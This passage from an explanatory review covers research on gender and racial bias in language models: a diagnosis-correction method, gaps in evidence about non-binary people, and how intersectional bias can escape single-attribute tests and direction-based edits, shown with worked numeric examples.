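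That method adjusts the model's "yes" or "no" answer without editing gender. It compares the model's preference at an early layer with its preference at the last one. If the model prefers the same answer at both layers and the preference has grown enough, the method pushes the final answer towards it. If the preference has hardly grown, the method pushes against an early "yes" but leaves an early "no" unchanged. If the preferred answer differs between the two layers, the method makes no change. Over all 16 diseases, the share of diagnoses that depended on the gender word fell from 25.1% to 21.5%. For high blood pressure, it fell from 53.5% to 38.0%.

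Even here, where the average improved, dependence on gender increased for two diseases, from 24.4% to 27.8% for high triglycerides and from 30.2% to 33.8% for poor circulation in the veins. When the researchers applied the correction to every document instead of only selected ones, the share of correct positive diagnoses that it made incorrect rose from 0.1% to 6.4%.

### Non-binary people

Almost none of this evidence concerns non-binary people. Both the translation study and the hiring study treat gender as binary, as their researchers acknowledge. Manna and colleagues used "they" only to find out which of two genders a model defaults to, and left out translations with no visible gender.

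The closest evidence about non-binary people concerns neutral wording. The neutral sentences in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* use nouns and pronouns that do not identify anyone as non-binary. A sentence about "the firefighter" and "they" may refer to a woman, a man, a non-binary person or nobody in particular. Producing such sentences does not show that a model would describe a non-binary person accurately or treat them fairly in a hiring decision.

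*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) studies search models, which rank documents for a query. It computes separate steering vectors for male against female, male against neutral, and female against neutral.

Bias tests should also compare women and men with people described by singular "they", because a single axis may not cover all three categories. Suppose that the average activations in two dimensions are (1, 0) for texts about women, (−1, 0) for texts about men and (0, 2) for texts with singular "they". The direction from men to women runs along the first dimension. Clamping that dimension to 0, the midpoint between women and men, moves both of their averages to (0, 0) but leaves the average for "they" at (0, 2). A bias score that compares only women and men would then be perfect because the model can no longer distinguish them, but the model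 can still single out anyone described as "they".

Removing a second direction would bring the three averages together but would also make it harder for the model to use the right pronoun for someone who goes by "they". Other edits cause the same loss of factual gender information for "sister" and "she".

### Combinations of race and gender

Equal results for women and men, and for Black and white people, do not guarantee equal results for Black women. In this invented example, each group has 100 applicants:

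| | Women invited | Men invited | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 | 70 | 120 of 200 |
| White | 70 | 50 | 120 of 200 |
| Both races | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | |

If a model scores Black women and white men 20 points below Black men and white women, separate tests for race and gender would find no gap. *HInter* (2025) calls a difference that involves two or more attributes an intersectional bias. It presents a tool for finding these biases, including ones that tests of a single attribute miss, and the tool found some when GPT-3.5 judged the sentiment of film reviews. The number of combinations grows quickly with each added attribute, so thorough testing requires many more tests.

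The usual way of finding directions, subtracting one group's average from another's, can miss these biases too. Let $a$ be 1 for women and −1 for men, and $b$ be 1 for Black people and −1 for white people. Suppose the model has a feature equal to $a \times b$, which is 1 for Black women and white men, and −1 for Black men and white women. If the four groups are the same size, the feature averages zero among women, among men, among Black people and among white people. Comparing women with men, or Black people with white people, would therefore not detect it, and an edit to the race and gender directions could leave it in place.

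It is not known whether language models have such features or whether the features affect hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks varied race and gender together, so their experiment produced decisions for all four combinations, but their published tables give acceptance rates only for race and gender separately. They leave intersectional bias to future work.
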